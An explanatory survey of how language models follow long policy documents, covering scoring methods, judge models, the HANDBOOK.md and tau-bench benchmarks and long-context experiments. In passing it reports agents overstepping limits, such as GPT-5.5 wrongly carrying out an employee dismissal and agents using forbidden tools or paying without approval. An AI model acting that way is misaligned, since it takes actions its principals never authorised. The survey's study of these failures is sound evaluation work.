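# How well language models follow very long policy documents

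## What a long policy document asks of a model, and how compliance is scored

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Businesses that build on one usually start by giving it a policy document, a text of standing rules such as how to address customers, which refunds it may grant, and when to pass a case to a person. The business puts this document in the model's prompt or in a file the model must read, and expects the model to follow it in every later answer and action. Policy documents range from a single page to the length of a staff handbook, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how well models follow the long ones.

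### How the rules reach the model

Models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic counts everything in a request towards the limit, including instructions, conversation, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and the answer itself. Some of Anthropic's Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for its most capable model. A 50,000-token rulebook takes up about a twentieth of a window that size, so space is rarely the problem, at least at the start of a session.

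A policy usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions from the developer or operator that come before the user's first message. An agent can also get its policy from a file. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It writes a tool call (a structured request such as "search the inbox for invoices"), the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next. A policy file enters the context as a tool result when the agent opens it, and if the agent never does, the rules in it have no effect. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), for example, placed company handbooks of roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens in the agent's working folder as PDF, Word and HTML files.

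*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends putting rules in a tree of files that the model opens only when a task needs them. Anthropic reports that it cut over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. Those evaluations don't measure how often the model would have followed the deleted rules, so the result is evidence about usefulness more than compliance.

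Sizes vary enormously. An early customer-service test called τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, has policies of about 1,000 tokens. Even at that length a capable agent often failed, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. The same researchers, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, put policy prompts in real use at up to about 50,000 tokens, without exact figures because the prompts are proprietary. Between these lie the prompts that Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected from 50 working applications. With a user's request attached they average 1,723 words, and the longest has 15,630, or around 21,000 tokens. (The paper gives the unit as words in most places and as tokens in a few.)

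One commercial example is the core prompt of Anthropic's chat product, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It is about 28,000 characters long, or roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The full prompt is longer. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) asked the model about a rule missing from the published text, and its answer described further blocks for particular tools and features, which Anthropic does not publish.

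Anthropic's constitution for Claude is much longer, at over 35,000 tokens according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). However, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of the training process. A model that has absorbed a text in training does not need to find it in the context, so results about policies supplied in context do not carry over to policies learned in training, or the reverse.

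### Four abilities behind one obeyed rule

Suppose a handbook contains the rule "expenses over $5,000 need a manager's approval", and an email asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $5,600 tonight. Obeying the rule takes four abilities, which a single test score combines.

The agent first has to find the rule. The email does not mention approval, and the rule may be under a heading, such as "Delegated authority", that shares no words with the email. The agent then has to remember the $5,000 threshold and the need for a manager's approval accurately at the right moment, perhaps thirty tool calls after reading the handbook. It also has to work out what the rule requires in this case, which is easy for a single $5,600 invoice but harder if the supplier has sent two $2,800 invoices on the same day, or if a manager is requesting money for their own expense. Finally, the agent has to act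 on its conclusion by leaving the invoice unpaid, asking a manager and waiting, even though the sender wants the money tonight.

The company's records show the same wrong payment whichever ability failed. To tell the causes apart, experimenters change one thing and see whether the errors go away. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test called MMMT-IF, which scattered requirements about the form of the answer over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models could evidently carry out many requirements that they had failed to pick up from the conversation. But repetition also moves the requirements closer to the answer, so the gain combines the effects of finding them and recalling them.

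Qi and colleagues tested how often models break a conditional rule because they misjudge whether its condition is met. They took conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the condition so that the rule always applied, and ran the models again. If a model now obeyed, the researchers attributed the original error to misjudging the condition. This accounted for more than 30% of the errors. In the remaining cases, the models still broke the rule after the condition was removed.

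### Which rules count in a given case

A handbook may contain four hundred rules, of which only six, the active rules, apply to paying an invoice. If scoring covered all the rules, a model could get credit for every rule that never came up. Qi and colleagues therefore leave a conditional rule out of the score when its condition is not met. This means the score doesn't penalize excessive caution on that rule, so an agent loses no points for asking a manager to approve a $40 lunch that doesn't need approval.

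Rules also divide into requirements, which call for an action, and prohibitions, which forbid one. Claude's published prompt has many of both. For example, the model must state the answer in one or two sentences after its last tool call, and it must not use bullet points when it declines a task. The expense rule combines a requirement and a prohibition, since the agent must ask the manager and must not pay beforehand. A test needs to cover both halves, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. The prohibition also takes more reading to check. One email to the manager is enough to show that the agent asked, but a checker has to read the whole record to show that it never paid early.

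### Two scores and the arithmetic between them

Per-rule compliance is the share of individual rules that the model obeys, averaged over answers. The strict pass rate is the share of answers or tasks in which the model meets every checked requirement. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, define the pair for a test with *m* answers and *n* rules in each. Let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if answer *i* obeys rule *j*, and 0 if it does not. Then

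$$\text{per-rule compliance} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad\quad \text{strict pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The strict score is the product of the scores for each rule, so failing one rule makes the whole score zero. If the model obeys each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and failures on different rules are independent, the strict pass rate is *pⁿ*.

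| Per-rule compliance | Strict, 10 rules | Strict, 40 rules | Strict, 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |

A model that obeys each rule 99% of the time would break at least one rule in nearly two out of three answers when 100 rules are active. In this calculation, *n* is the number of active rules that the tester checks, so a handbook with 400 stated rules but only ten active ones belongs in the first column.

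Real failures are not independent, so the true strict rate can be far from *pⁿ*. If all the failures occur in the same few answers, the strict rate can be as high as *p*. If every failure occurs in a different answer, it drops to 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or to zero where that is negative. For 40 rules at 99% each, the strict rate can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 99%, compared with 67% if failures were independent.

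Qi and colleagues built the AgentIF test from 50 applications. Forty of the system prompts came from the code-sharing site GitHub, including those of the coding tool Cursor and the agent Manus, and ten came from industry. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted user requests for each application and people rewrote them, which left 707 combinations of prompt and request. GPT-4o then extracted the rules block by block, and people checked every one. This produced 8,415 rules, an average of 11.9 per combination.

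Of the 15 models tested, o1-mini had the highest per-rule compliance, at 59.8%, and QwQ-32B had the highest strict pass rate, at 27.2% of prompts with every rule followed. If every prompt had 11.9 independent rules, o1-mini's per-rule compliance would give a strict pass rate of about 0.2%, but its measured rate was 26.9%. Failures must therefore cluster in some prompts, and the number of rules also varies between prompts. A prompt with two or three active rules is easy to pass, and it counts as much towards the strict pass rate as a prompt with thirty.

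Compliance varied widely with the kind of rule. The o1-mini model obeyed 59.8% of rules stated plainly in the prompt, 37.5% of conditional rules, and 80.8% of rules conveyed through an example. It obeyed 43.2% of rules about tools, and across the four models whose errors the researchers examined, the main errors were using forbidden tools and leaving out required ones. About a quarter of the prompts also contained rules about other rules, and models did worst when these required them to select which of several rules to follow.

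The strict pass rate was nearly zero for every model when the prompt exceeded 6,000 words. Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid overly long instructions. That may be good advice, but the long and short prompts came from different applications and probably also differ in the number and difficulty of their rules. The pass rates are also dated, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. On AdvancedIF, a more recent test that Kutomanov describes, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of dialogues, which had up to 20 criteria each.

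That figure cannot be compared with AgentIF's 27.2% to measure progress. A strict pass rate falls when the tester adds a check, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. A wrong date format also lowers the rate as much as an unauthorised payment does. Per-rule compliance is less sensitive to the number of checks, but it is a poor measure of how often a model gets a whole job right.

### Checking by program and by judge model

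Both scores depend on judging each rule correctly. A program can check rules about things that can be counted or are recorded, such as the number of words, the presence of a phrase, or whether a payment left the account. For tone, or for whether an explanation is complete, testers mostly use a judge model, a second language model that reads the answer or the log and decides whether it follows the rule. AgentIF uses both methods, sometimes on the same rule. If an abstract must have at least 100 words, for example, the judge model finds the abstract and a program counts its words.

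Language models used as judges can be much too lenient. Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions at once, all checkable by a program, such as required words, length limits, letter case and punctuation. They then compared the program's scores with those of GPT-4o acting as judge. With five instructions, the strict pass rate was 0.574 by program and 0.815 by judge. With ten, it was 0.213 by program and 0.657 by judge, about three times as high. The judge's scores also hid most of the decline between five and ten instructions, which was 36 points by program and 16 by judge. Strict scoring magnifies this leniency, because an answer that breaks one rule in ten passes if the judge misses that one violation.

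Judges have improved since GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 human-labelled cases, each pairing one output with one criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge marks as satisfied and the share of broken criteria that it marks as broken. Guessing scores 50. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the best judge scored 94.7 and human annotators scored 94.5. On logs of coding agents, which average 49,000 tokens, the best judge scored 89.4 and the humans 90.5.

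The best judges are now about as good as a trained person at scoring one rule at a time, but their errors compound across rules. A judge that is right 89% of the time on each rule gets all of ten independent verdicts right in only about a third of cases. *OpenComputer* (2026) measured this effect on 120 computer tasks. On single checklist items, the judge agreed with human annotators 92.2% of the time and a program agreed with them 97.3% of the time, a gap of five percentage points. On whole tasks, the judge matched the human verdict in 95 cases (79%) and the program did so in 113 (94%), a gap of fifteen points.

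Judges sometimes make mistakes because they assess the general drift of an answer instead of the criterion. In an example Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a hidden instruction told an assistant never to reveal passwords from a certain file and never to mention the instruction. The assistant refused to reveal the password but cited the instruction as its reason. Asked whether the assistant had kept its system prompt to itself, the judge wrongly answered yes because the assistant had refused. Judges also have difficulty with long logs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, they agreed well with people on whether an agent had read a file or damaged its environment, but struggled to judge instruction following, which required tracing all of the agent's actions.

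How researchers validate a judge therefore matters as much as which judge they use. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of long conversations, has a judge rule on each active constraint separately at every turn, which avoids one source of confusion. *SEQUOR* validated candidate judges on single answers that a model had deliberately written to satisfy or violate a constraint. Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental ones, so accuracy on these answers is best read as an upper limit on a judge's accuracy when models are trying to comply.

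*The Stability Trap* (2026) sensibly recommends using code to check everything countable and judges to assess tone and meaning. Many business rules need both. For the expense rule, a program can check that no money left the account before the manager replied. But if the reply was "fine by me if finance is happy", a judge has to decide whether the manager approved.

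## Tests with whole company handbooks

HANDBOOK.md is a test built on company handbooks in which programs, rather than judge models, check every criterion. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in June 2026. A later paper by Panavas and colleagues, who all work at Surge AI, gives scores up to July. The test has 65 tasks set in ten fictional companies, two in each of five fields: finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. An agent acts as an office assistant and gets a request of about 50 words, for example to deal with the day's unread email according to the handbook. Almost everything else the agent needs to know is in the handbook.

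Specialists in each field wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies. The versions in the tasks run from 20 to 124 pages, with a median of 14,900 tokens. The handbook of a fictional university has 19 sections, from definitions and staff contacts at the start to email templates at the end. A procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority named in section 4, a deadline in section 9 and a template in section 18, so an agent that reads only the section about its task will often miss part of the rule.

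The agent has 82 tools for reading and writing files, sending email, posting in the workplace chat program Slack, editing a calendar, updating tickets in the task tracker Jira and running an online shop. All 82 are available in every task, so the agent can't tell from the list which ones it needs. The company's folder typically contains ten files, some of them distractors or out of date, and in two tasks it includes an old copy of the handbook. In other tasks, a message legitimately changes the rules, for instance because the handbook's author sent it, and an agent that keeps following the written handbook will fail.

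An average run takes 17 steps and 30 tool calls, and the agent is not allowed to ask the user for more information. By comparison, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

Each task has between 3 and 27 criteria, for a total of 824. A short program checks each criterion by inspecting the files, mailboxes, calendars and tickets as the agent left them. Of the criteria, 592 cover things that should have happened and 232 (28%) cover things that should not have. Criteria for things that should not have happened make up 22% of the total in medical billing and 38% in logistics, and seven tasks have none. Each model attempts every task four times, for 260 trials per model, and the scores are strict pass rates.

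### Why every task has a different handbook

If many tasks share one policy, a model can learn it from repeated exposure and then answer from memory. A good score would no longer show that the model can follow a document it has just read, which is what a company with its own rules needs. Panavas and colleagues therefore altered the base handbook for each task, changing the details that decide the outcome, such as who may authorise a dismissal, how large an expense needs a manager's approval, or whether a laboratory result stays valid for six months or twelve. If the altered copy cuts that period from twelve months to six, an agent that relies on its memory of the base handbook will submit an eight-month-old result to the insurer and fail the task.

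This protection is weaker for Surge AI's tasks because the company has published all 65, along with their altered handbooks and checking programs. Panavas and colleagues recommend the tasks for training as well as testing. A model developed after June could have trained on these exact files. There is no evidence that any model did, but only a test with newly altered handbooks would settle whether this has affected scores.

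### An example: three exit interviews

In one task, Jennifer Alexander, who works at the fictional university, asks the agent to schedule exit interviews for departing employees in the calendar of a colleague called Nicole. An intern has already worked on this, and Alexander wants to be sure nobody was left out.

The agent first has to work out who needs an interview from section 12.5 of a 41-page handbook and 17 Jira tickets, some of which record departures. It then has to schedule the interviews. Nicole, who wrote the handbook, has emailed some changes to the procedure, and Alexander asks the agent to follow her email wherever it conflicts with the handbook. The departing employees have replied with their own constraints, and Alexander rules out today and tomorrow. Each interview also needs a free slot in a calendar that already holds 283 events. The agent will get the schedule wrong if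 it relies on only one of these sources.

Three of the eight criteria specify the correct result:

- James Smith, 12 February 2026, 3:30 to 4:30 pm
- Teresa Romero, 13 February, 9:00 to 9:30 am
- Gabriel Tran, 20 February, 2:00 to 2:30 pm

The other five check that the agent changed nothing else. The calendar must contain exactly 286 events, the mailbox its original seven emails and Jira its original 17 tickets. The three employees' tickets must still have two comments each, and their rows in the staff list must be unchanged.

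Those five criteria are quite strict. An agent that emails the three employees to confirm their times will fail, because the mailbox then holds more than seven messages, although a confirmation would be polite in many offices. The criteria also overlap. If the agent overlooks Gabriel Tran, it fails the criteria for both that interview and the calendar total, which comes to 285. Panavas and colleagues classify the second failure as incorrect behaviour, even though the agent did nothing that the handbook forbids. The 28% is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the test concerns prohibitions.

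### Scores from June to November 2026

When Surge AI released the test in June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came first, passing 21.9% of the trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21.5%. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 36.2%. On 23 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. Other developers' models improved faster than Anthropic's in relative terms.

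| Model family | Best score in July | Best score in November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 36.2% (Fable 5) | 52.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Grok | 15.8% (Grok 4.5) | 44.0% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gemini | 11.2% (3.5 Flash) | 36.6% (4 Argon) |
| Muse Spark | 13.5% (1.1) | 33.9% (1.3) |

None of the top six models on the November leaderboard is from OpenAI, whose best score in July was 23.5%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not among the six, so the best available model may already score higher than 52.3%.

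Small differences between these scores could be due to chance. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the four trials of a task are independent, and about 6 if all four always have the same result. Second and third place in November are therefore effectively tied, but the rise from 21.9% to 52.3% in five months is far too large to be chance.

The same caution applies to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The July results include ten models at two settings each. At the higher setting, seven models scored between 1.1 and 3.0 points higher, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the same, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, scored 2.7 points lower. The largest gain, for Opus 4.8, was eight more passes in 260 trials. None of these differences is reliable on its own, but seven gains and one loss suggest a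 small benefit.

Panavas and colleagues suggest that the pattern is uneven because extra reasoning helps a model that has read the relevant passage but failed to draw the right conclusion, and does not help one that never read the passage. They also found cases in which a model reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it after further reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but differences of a few trials are too small to confirm it.

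Models that generated more text did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.5 generated about 13,000 tokens per trial. Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting generated close to 60,000 and cost roughly three times as much, but scored almost the same. Several weaker models generated 45,000 to 55,000 tokens per trial and passed fewer than one trial in ten.

### Near misses

Panavas and colleagues also calculated how often each model would pass if it were allowed one failed criterion per trial. The pass rate of Opus 4.8 at maximum effort rises from 21.9% to about 46%, and that of GPT-5.5 rises from 21.5% to about 32%.

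It helps to compare these figures with what independent errors would produce. If an agent meets each of *n* criteria with probability *p*, the chance that it misses at most one is

$$p^{\,n} + n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)$$

The average task has 12.7 criteria, so a strict pass rate of 21.9% implies that *p* is about 0.887. The formula then gives 0.219 + 0.353, or about 57%. But the number of criteria varies widely between tasks, and using each task's actual number, as the last column below does, lowers the prediction to about 53%.

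| Model and setting | Strict score | One miss forgiven | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 21.9% | about 46% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default | 18.9% | about 41% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% | 52% |

All three fall short of the prediction, which means that failures cluster. There are two likely reasons. First, a single wrong decision can break several criteria at once, as with the overlooked exit interview. In another task, GPT-5.5 wrongly carried out a dismissal: it filed a ticket, had the employee's access revoked, requested final pay, announced the departure in Slack and updated the staff list. Second, a task may be hard for a given model, which then does badly on it in all four trials but passes easier tasks without a mistake. Separating these causes would require results for individual tasks, which the paper does not give.

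Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have nearly identical strict scores, but Opus 4.8 more often fails by a single criterion. In about 31% of the trials that Opus 4.8 failed at maximum effort, it missed only one criterion, compared with about 13% for GPT-5.5. The paper's summary that forgiving one miss roughly doubles the leaders' scores therefore fits Opus 4.8 much better than GPT-5.5.

A near miss can still be serious. Panavas and colleagues report that the missed criterion was frequently a control, such as an approval or a requirement to put a case on hold, though they do not say how frequently. A model that misses a control may send a payment without approval, even if it fills in the spreadsheet correctly.

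### What the scores cannot show

HANDBOOK.md does not measure how much a handbook's length adds to the difficulty. Panavas and colleagues tested each task with only one handbook length. They list the length of every handbook but publish no scores by length, and the leaderboard gives only overall results.

Even with such a breakdown, the cause of poor results would be hard to identify. The six handbooks longer than 60,000 tokens all belong to one logistics company, and every other handbook is under 38,000. The finance handbooks are all under 15,000. The six longest are also all PDFs, and 46% of the criteria for their tasks concern incorrect behaviour, compared with 28% for the whole test. If agents did poorly on those six, the reason might be the length, the company's procedures, the file format or the kind of criteria.

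Only seven of the 65 handbooks exceed 100 pages, although Surge AI presents the test as one of following a 100-page handbook. The median handbook has 14,900 tokens, or about 11,000 words. Page counts are a poor guide to length, since one 81-page PDF contains 61,300 tokens and one 109-page web document contains 36,100.

A trial can also fail for reasons unrelated to following rules. The agent has to find the handbook, extract its text, read tables, edit spreadsheets and use a calendar correctly, and a mistake in any of these can look like a broken rule. Panavas and colleagues did exclude missing text as a cause when the agent had opened the whole handbook, because their software passed documents to the model in full and no run was long enough to trigger summarising of earlier context.

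The paper reports no experiment in which the agent received only the clauses that matter for each task, which would be one way to isolate the effect of the handbook. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.4% on CoreCraft, Surge AI's other simulation of office work, and 47.1% on HANDBOOK.md, but this is weak evidence that a long handbook makes office work harder because the two tests have different tasks. A new employee would probably fail some of the tasks too, but the paper gives no score for human workers, so it is difficult to say how far 52.3% is from competent work.

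Surge AI, which employs the paper's authors, also has a commercial interest in the result. It invites AI laboratories to commission benchmarks and builds environments such as CoreCraft for training agents, and low scores on a realistic test help advertise both. Anyone can inspect the grading by running the published tasks and reading the programs that check them, but the choice of tasks is harder to assess. Surge AI's staff revised each task over repeated model runs until they judged the grading fair. That does not make the 65 tasks representative of office work, so the pass rate is not a reliable estimate of how often agents would succeed in a real company.

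### Tests with shorter or different policies

The closest forerunner of HANDBOOK.md is τ-bench, a customer-service test that the software company Sierra launched in June 2024. In τ-bench, a simulated customer supplies information over several messages, so the agent must apply the policy while the customer is still making requests, which HANDBOOK.md does not test. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state that correct handling would have produced, so an unauthorised refund fails the task. All tasks in the same field share one short policy.

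A second version, τ²-bench (Barres et al.), followed in June 2025. It added technical support for a telephone company, where the customer can also use tools. The agent sometimes has to get the customer to carry out steps the agent cannot perform. The policies were not much more demanding than before.

The third version, which Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes, came out in March 2026. Its main addition for the study of long policies is τ-Knowledge, which simulates customer support at a financial technology company. The agent has to search a large collection of company documents for the relevant procedure instead of receiving one policy. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) also makes the agent discover from those documents which tools it can use. Many companies keep their rules scattered like this, so the test covers a difficulty that a single handbook doesn't. Failures are harder to interpret, though, because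 the agent may have broken a rule it had found or may never have found the rule.

Sierra also corrected faults in the older tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. Some failures recorded before the fixes were probably caused by faults in the test, so older τ-bench scores are hard to compare with newer ones.

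The most recent scores come from Sierra's *τ-Voice*, which tests agents that talk to customers by voice. The best result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra puts the later figure at about 79% of what text agents achieve, which implies roughly 85% for text. The text figure is well above the best HANDBOOK.md score, but the two tests differ in type of work and grading method as well as policy length, so the gap does not show how much a longer policy lowers scores.

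Two other tests use standard operating procedures, which are documents that set out the steps of a job. Panavas and colleagues describe SOP-Bench as a test of industrial procedures with simulated tools, on which agents had low success rates. In SOP-Bench, the user wants the agent to follow the procedure. If the task is to inspect a delivery, for instance, the procedure sets out how to do it, so the request doesn't conflict with the rules. The test therefore shows whether an agent can carry out a complicated procedure, but it shows less about whether the agent will refuse a request that company policy forbids.

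JourneyBench measures how closely an agent follows procedures in customer-support conversations. It represents each procedure as a graph of steps joined by the permitted moves between them, which makes it possible to check the order of the steps. Checking only the final database could miss a violation of a rule such as "verify the customer's identity before changing the account", because an agent that does both in the wrong order can still leave the database correct. HANDBOOK.md inspects only the final state of the files and services, so it can pass an agent that asked for approval after acting, unless a timestamp or log entry reveals the order.

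## What added length does when the task stays the same

To measure the effect of a policy's length, an experimenter has to hold the relevant rules, the request and the correct answer constant and vary only the amount of other text. Suppose an agent obeys the $5,000 expense rule in 95% of trials when the policy is two pages long, and in 80% after someone adds sixty pages about parking and pensions. In that case, the added length reduced compliance by 15 percentage points.

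Most comparisons of short and long documents change other things besides length. A longer handbook usually has more rules, and more of them apply to any one case. It also has more passages that resemble the relevant one, such as separate approval limits for travel and equipment. The agent may also have more records to work through. For reasons like these, neither AgentIF nor HANDBOOK.md isolates the effect of length.

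Comparisons can mislead when harder tasks also come with longer texts, as an experiment with logic problems shows. In the first version of *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), deeper proofs always came with longer texts, and a statistical analysis attributed most of the loss in accuracy to text length and almost none to the proof. When the researchers then asked questions of different depth about the same text, proof depth and text length reduced accuracy by comparable amounts.

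### Early tests of long inputs

In the first tests, models had to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. They soon scored close to 100%, partly because the question repeated words from the hidden sentence. Three later tests were harder.

RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) has 13 tasks, including finding several hidden items, counting words and following chains of variables such as "x2 = x1". Newer models have nearly solved it. GPT-5.4 scored 93% to 95% at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026). On OOLONG-synth, which requires classifying many short items and reporting totals, GPT-5.4 fell from 72% to 48% over the same range. But longer OOLONG-synth documents also contain more items to classify, so this decline is not due to length alone.

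NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes the words that the question and the relevant text share. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. An approval rule under the heading "Delegated authority" is hard to find for the same reason. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) extended this idea by varying how closely the hidden sentences resembled the question, and tested 18 models from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation. In short inputs, the stronger models answered well even when the resemblance was weak. As the researchers added irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster for the sentences that resembled the question less.

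*LIFBENCH* (2024) comes closer to testing instruction following. It puts a short instruction, such as to return certain items in a fixed format, after a long list or set of documents, and varies the length of that material from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o had the best overall score of the 20 models tested, at 0.758 out of 1, and most models did markedly worse beyond 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. They still formatted their answers well, but became much worse at picking out the relevant parts of the input. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The instruction is also always short and at the end, whereas in a policy document the rules themselves are long.

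### Problems that a model can copy but not solve

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate recalling a problem from solving it. They split each short problem into the evidence, which contains all the information needed, and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, small programming tasks, and simple sums of three variables from a list of 50.

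To check recall, the researchers reran the problems and told the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Only exact copies counted. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were as follows.

| Task | Correct, no added text | Correct, 30,000 tokens added | Exact copy, no added text | Exact copy, 30,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
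| School mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Exam questions | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100% | 89.2% |

The exam results support the paper's title best, because accuracy fell by 24 points while copying did not fall at all. "Perfect retrieval" is too strong for the other tasks. In school mathematics, copying fell by 10 points and accuracy by 12, so worse recall could explain most of the drop in accuracy. Mistral 7B, the other open model, lost 29 points in copying the exam questions and only 20 in answering them.

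The gap between the two tasks is clearer with less added text. With 7,500 tokens added, about half the length of a typical HANDBOOK.md handbook, Llama's accuracy fell by 59 points at adding variables but only 8 at copying.

A model that can copy a passage when told to may still fail to use it when solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore had the model first copy the relevant text, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only the copy. With 26,250 added tokens, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it achieved with no added text. An agent could do the same with a handbook by extracting the clauses for a case and deciding from those alone. But it would first have to find all the relevant clauses, which is much harder than copying one block from the start of the input.

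Larger commercial models lost less when the researchers tested them with 30,000 tokens of blank space in place of essays. GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 3 in programming, 1 on exam questions and none at adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. But Claude dropped from 82% to 15% on the exam questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it had stopped answering in the required form. The researchers did not check copying on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

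### Is it the length or the added text?

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried to add length without distraction, using both the blank space and masking. Masking hides the added tokens from the model's attention (the computation by which it weighs earlier tokens) but leaves the evidence and the question as far apart as before. On the exam questions, Llama lost 20 points with blank space and 21 with masking. It still lost 19 when the blank space came first and the evidence stood right before the question. They concluded that length by itself lowers performance.

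Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that neither method is a fair control. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which never occurs in training. To test this, Liu placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among 32,000 tokens of neutral text, such as random words. A small Qwen model found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the neutral text was visible, but only 48% to 54% when it was masked.

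Blank space also lowered accuracy. The same model answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly with no added text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. These results seriously weaken the case that length alone lowers accuracy, at least for finding facts. However, they come from very small models, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,096 tokens.

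Liu then replaced the neutral text with other statements about secret codes, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the measured loss came from inputs in which another statement gave the river a different code. These inputs don't indicate which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a folder with two conflicting versions of a handbook than to one handbook with many similar rules.

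Chroma tested the effect of adding statements that resemble the answer but that a careful reader can tell apart from it. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the added sentences gave the best advice from a professor or the worst advice from a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. A policy document presents a similar problem when an expense rule sits near different rules for travel and equipment. The 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it kept them as coherent essays. This has no established explanation, but handbooks are coherent, so tests that use random words as filler may underestimate the effect of a real document.

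### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Newer models that reason at length before answering are also sensitive to added text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. The complete problem came at the end, so the model did not have to search the extract for information.

| Model | Correct, problem alone | Correct, after the plays | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after the plays |
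|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The smallest drops in accuracy could be due to chance, but all five models scored lower and reasoned less. In their reasoning, they remarked only briefly that the plays were irrelevant and showed no sign of confusion about the task.

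The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B with added text used about 12% less reasoning than usual to reach its first candidate answer, and 36% less after that. To test whether the added text caused this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model generate them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 added tokens, although it was continuing the same reasoning.
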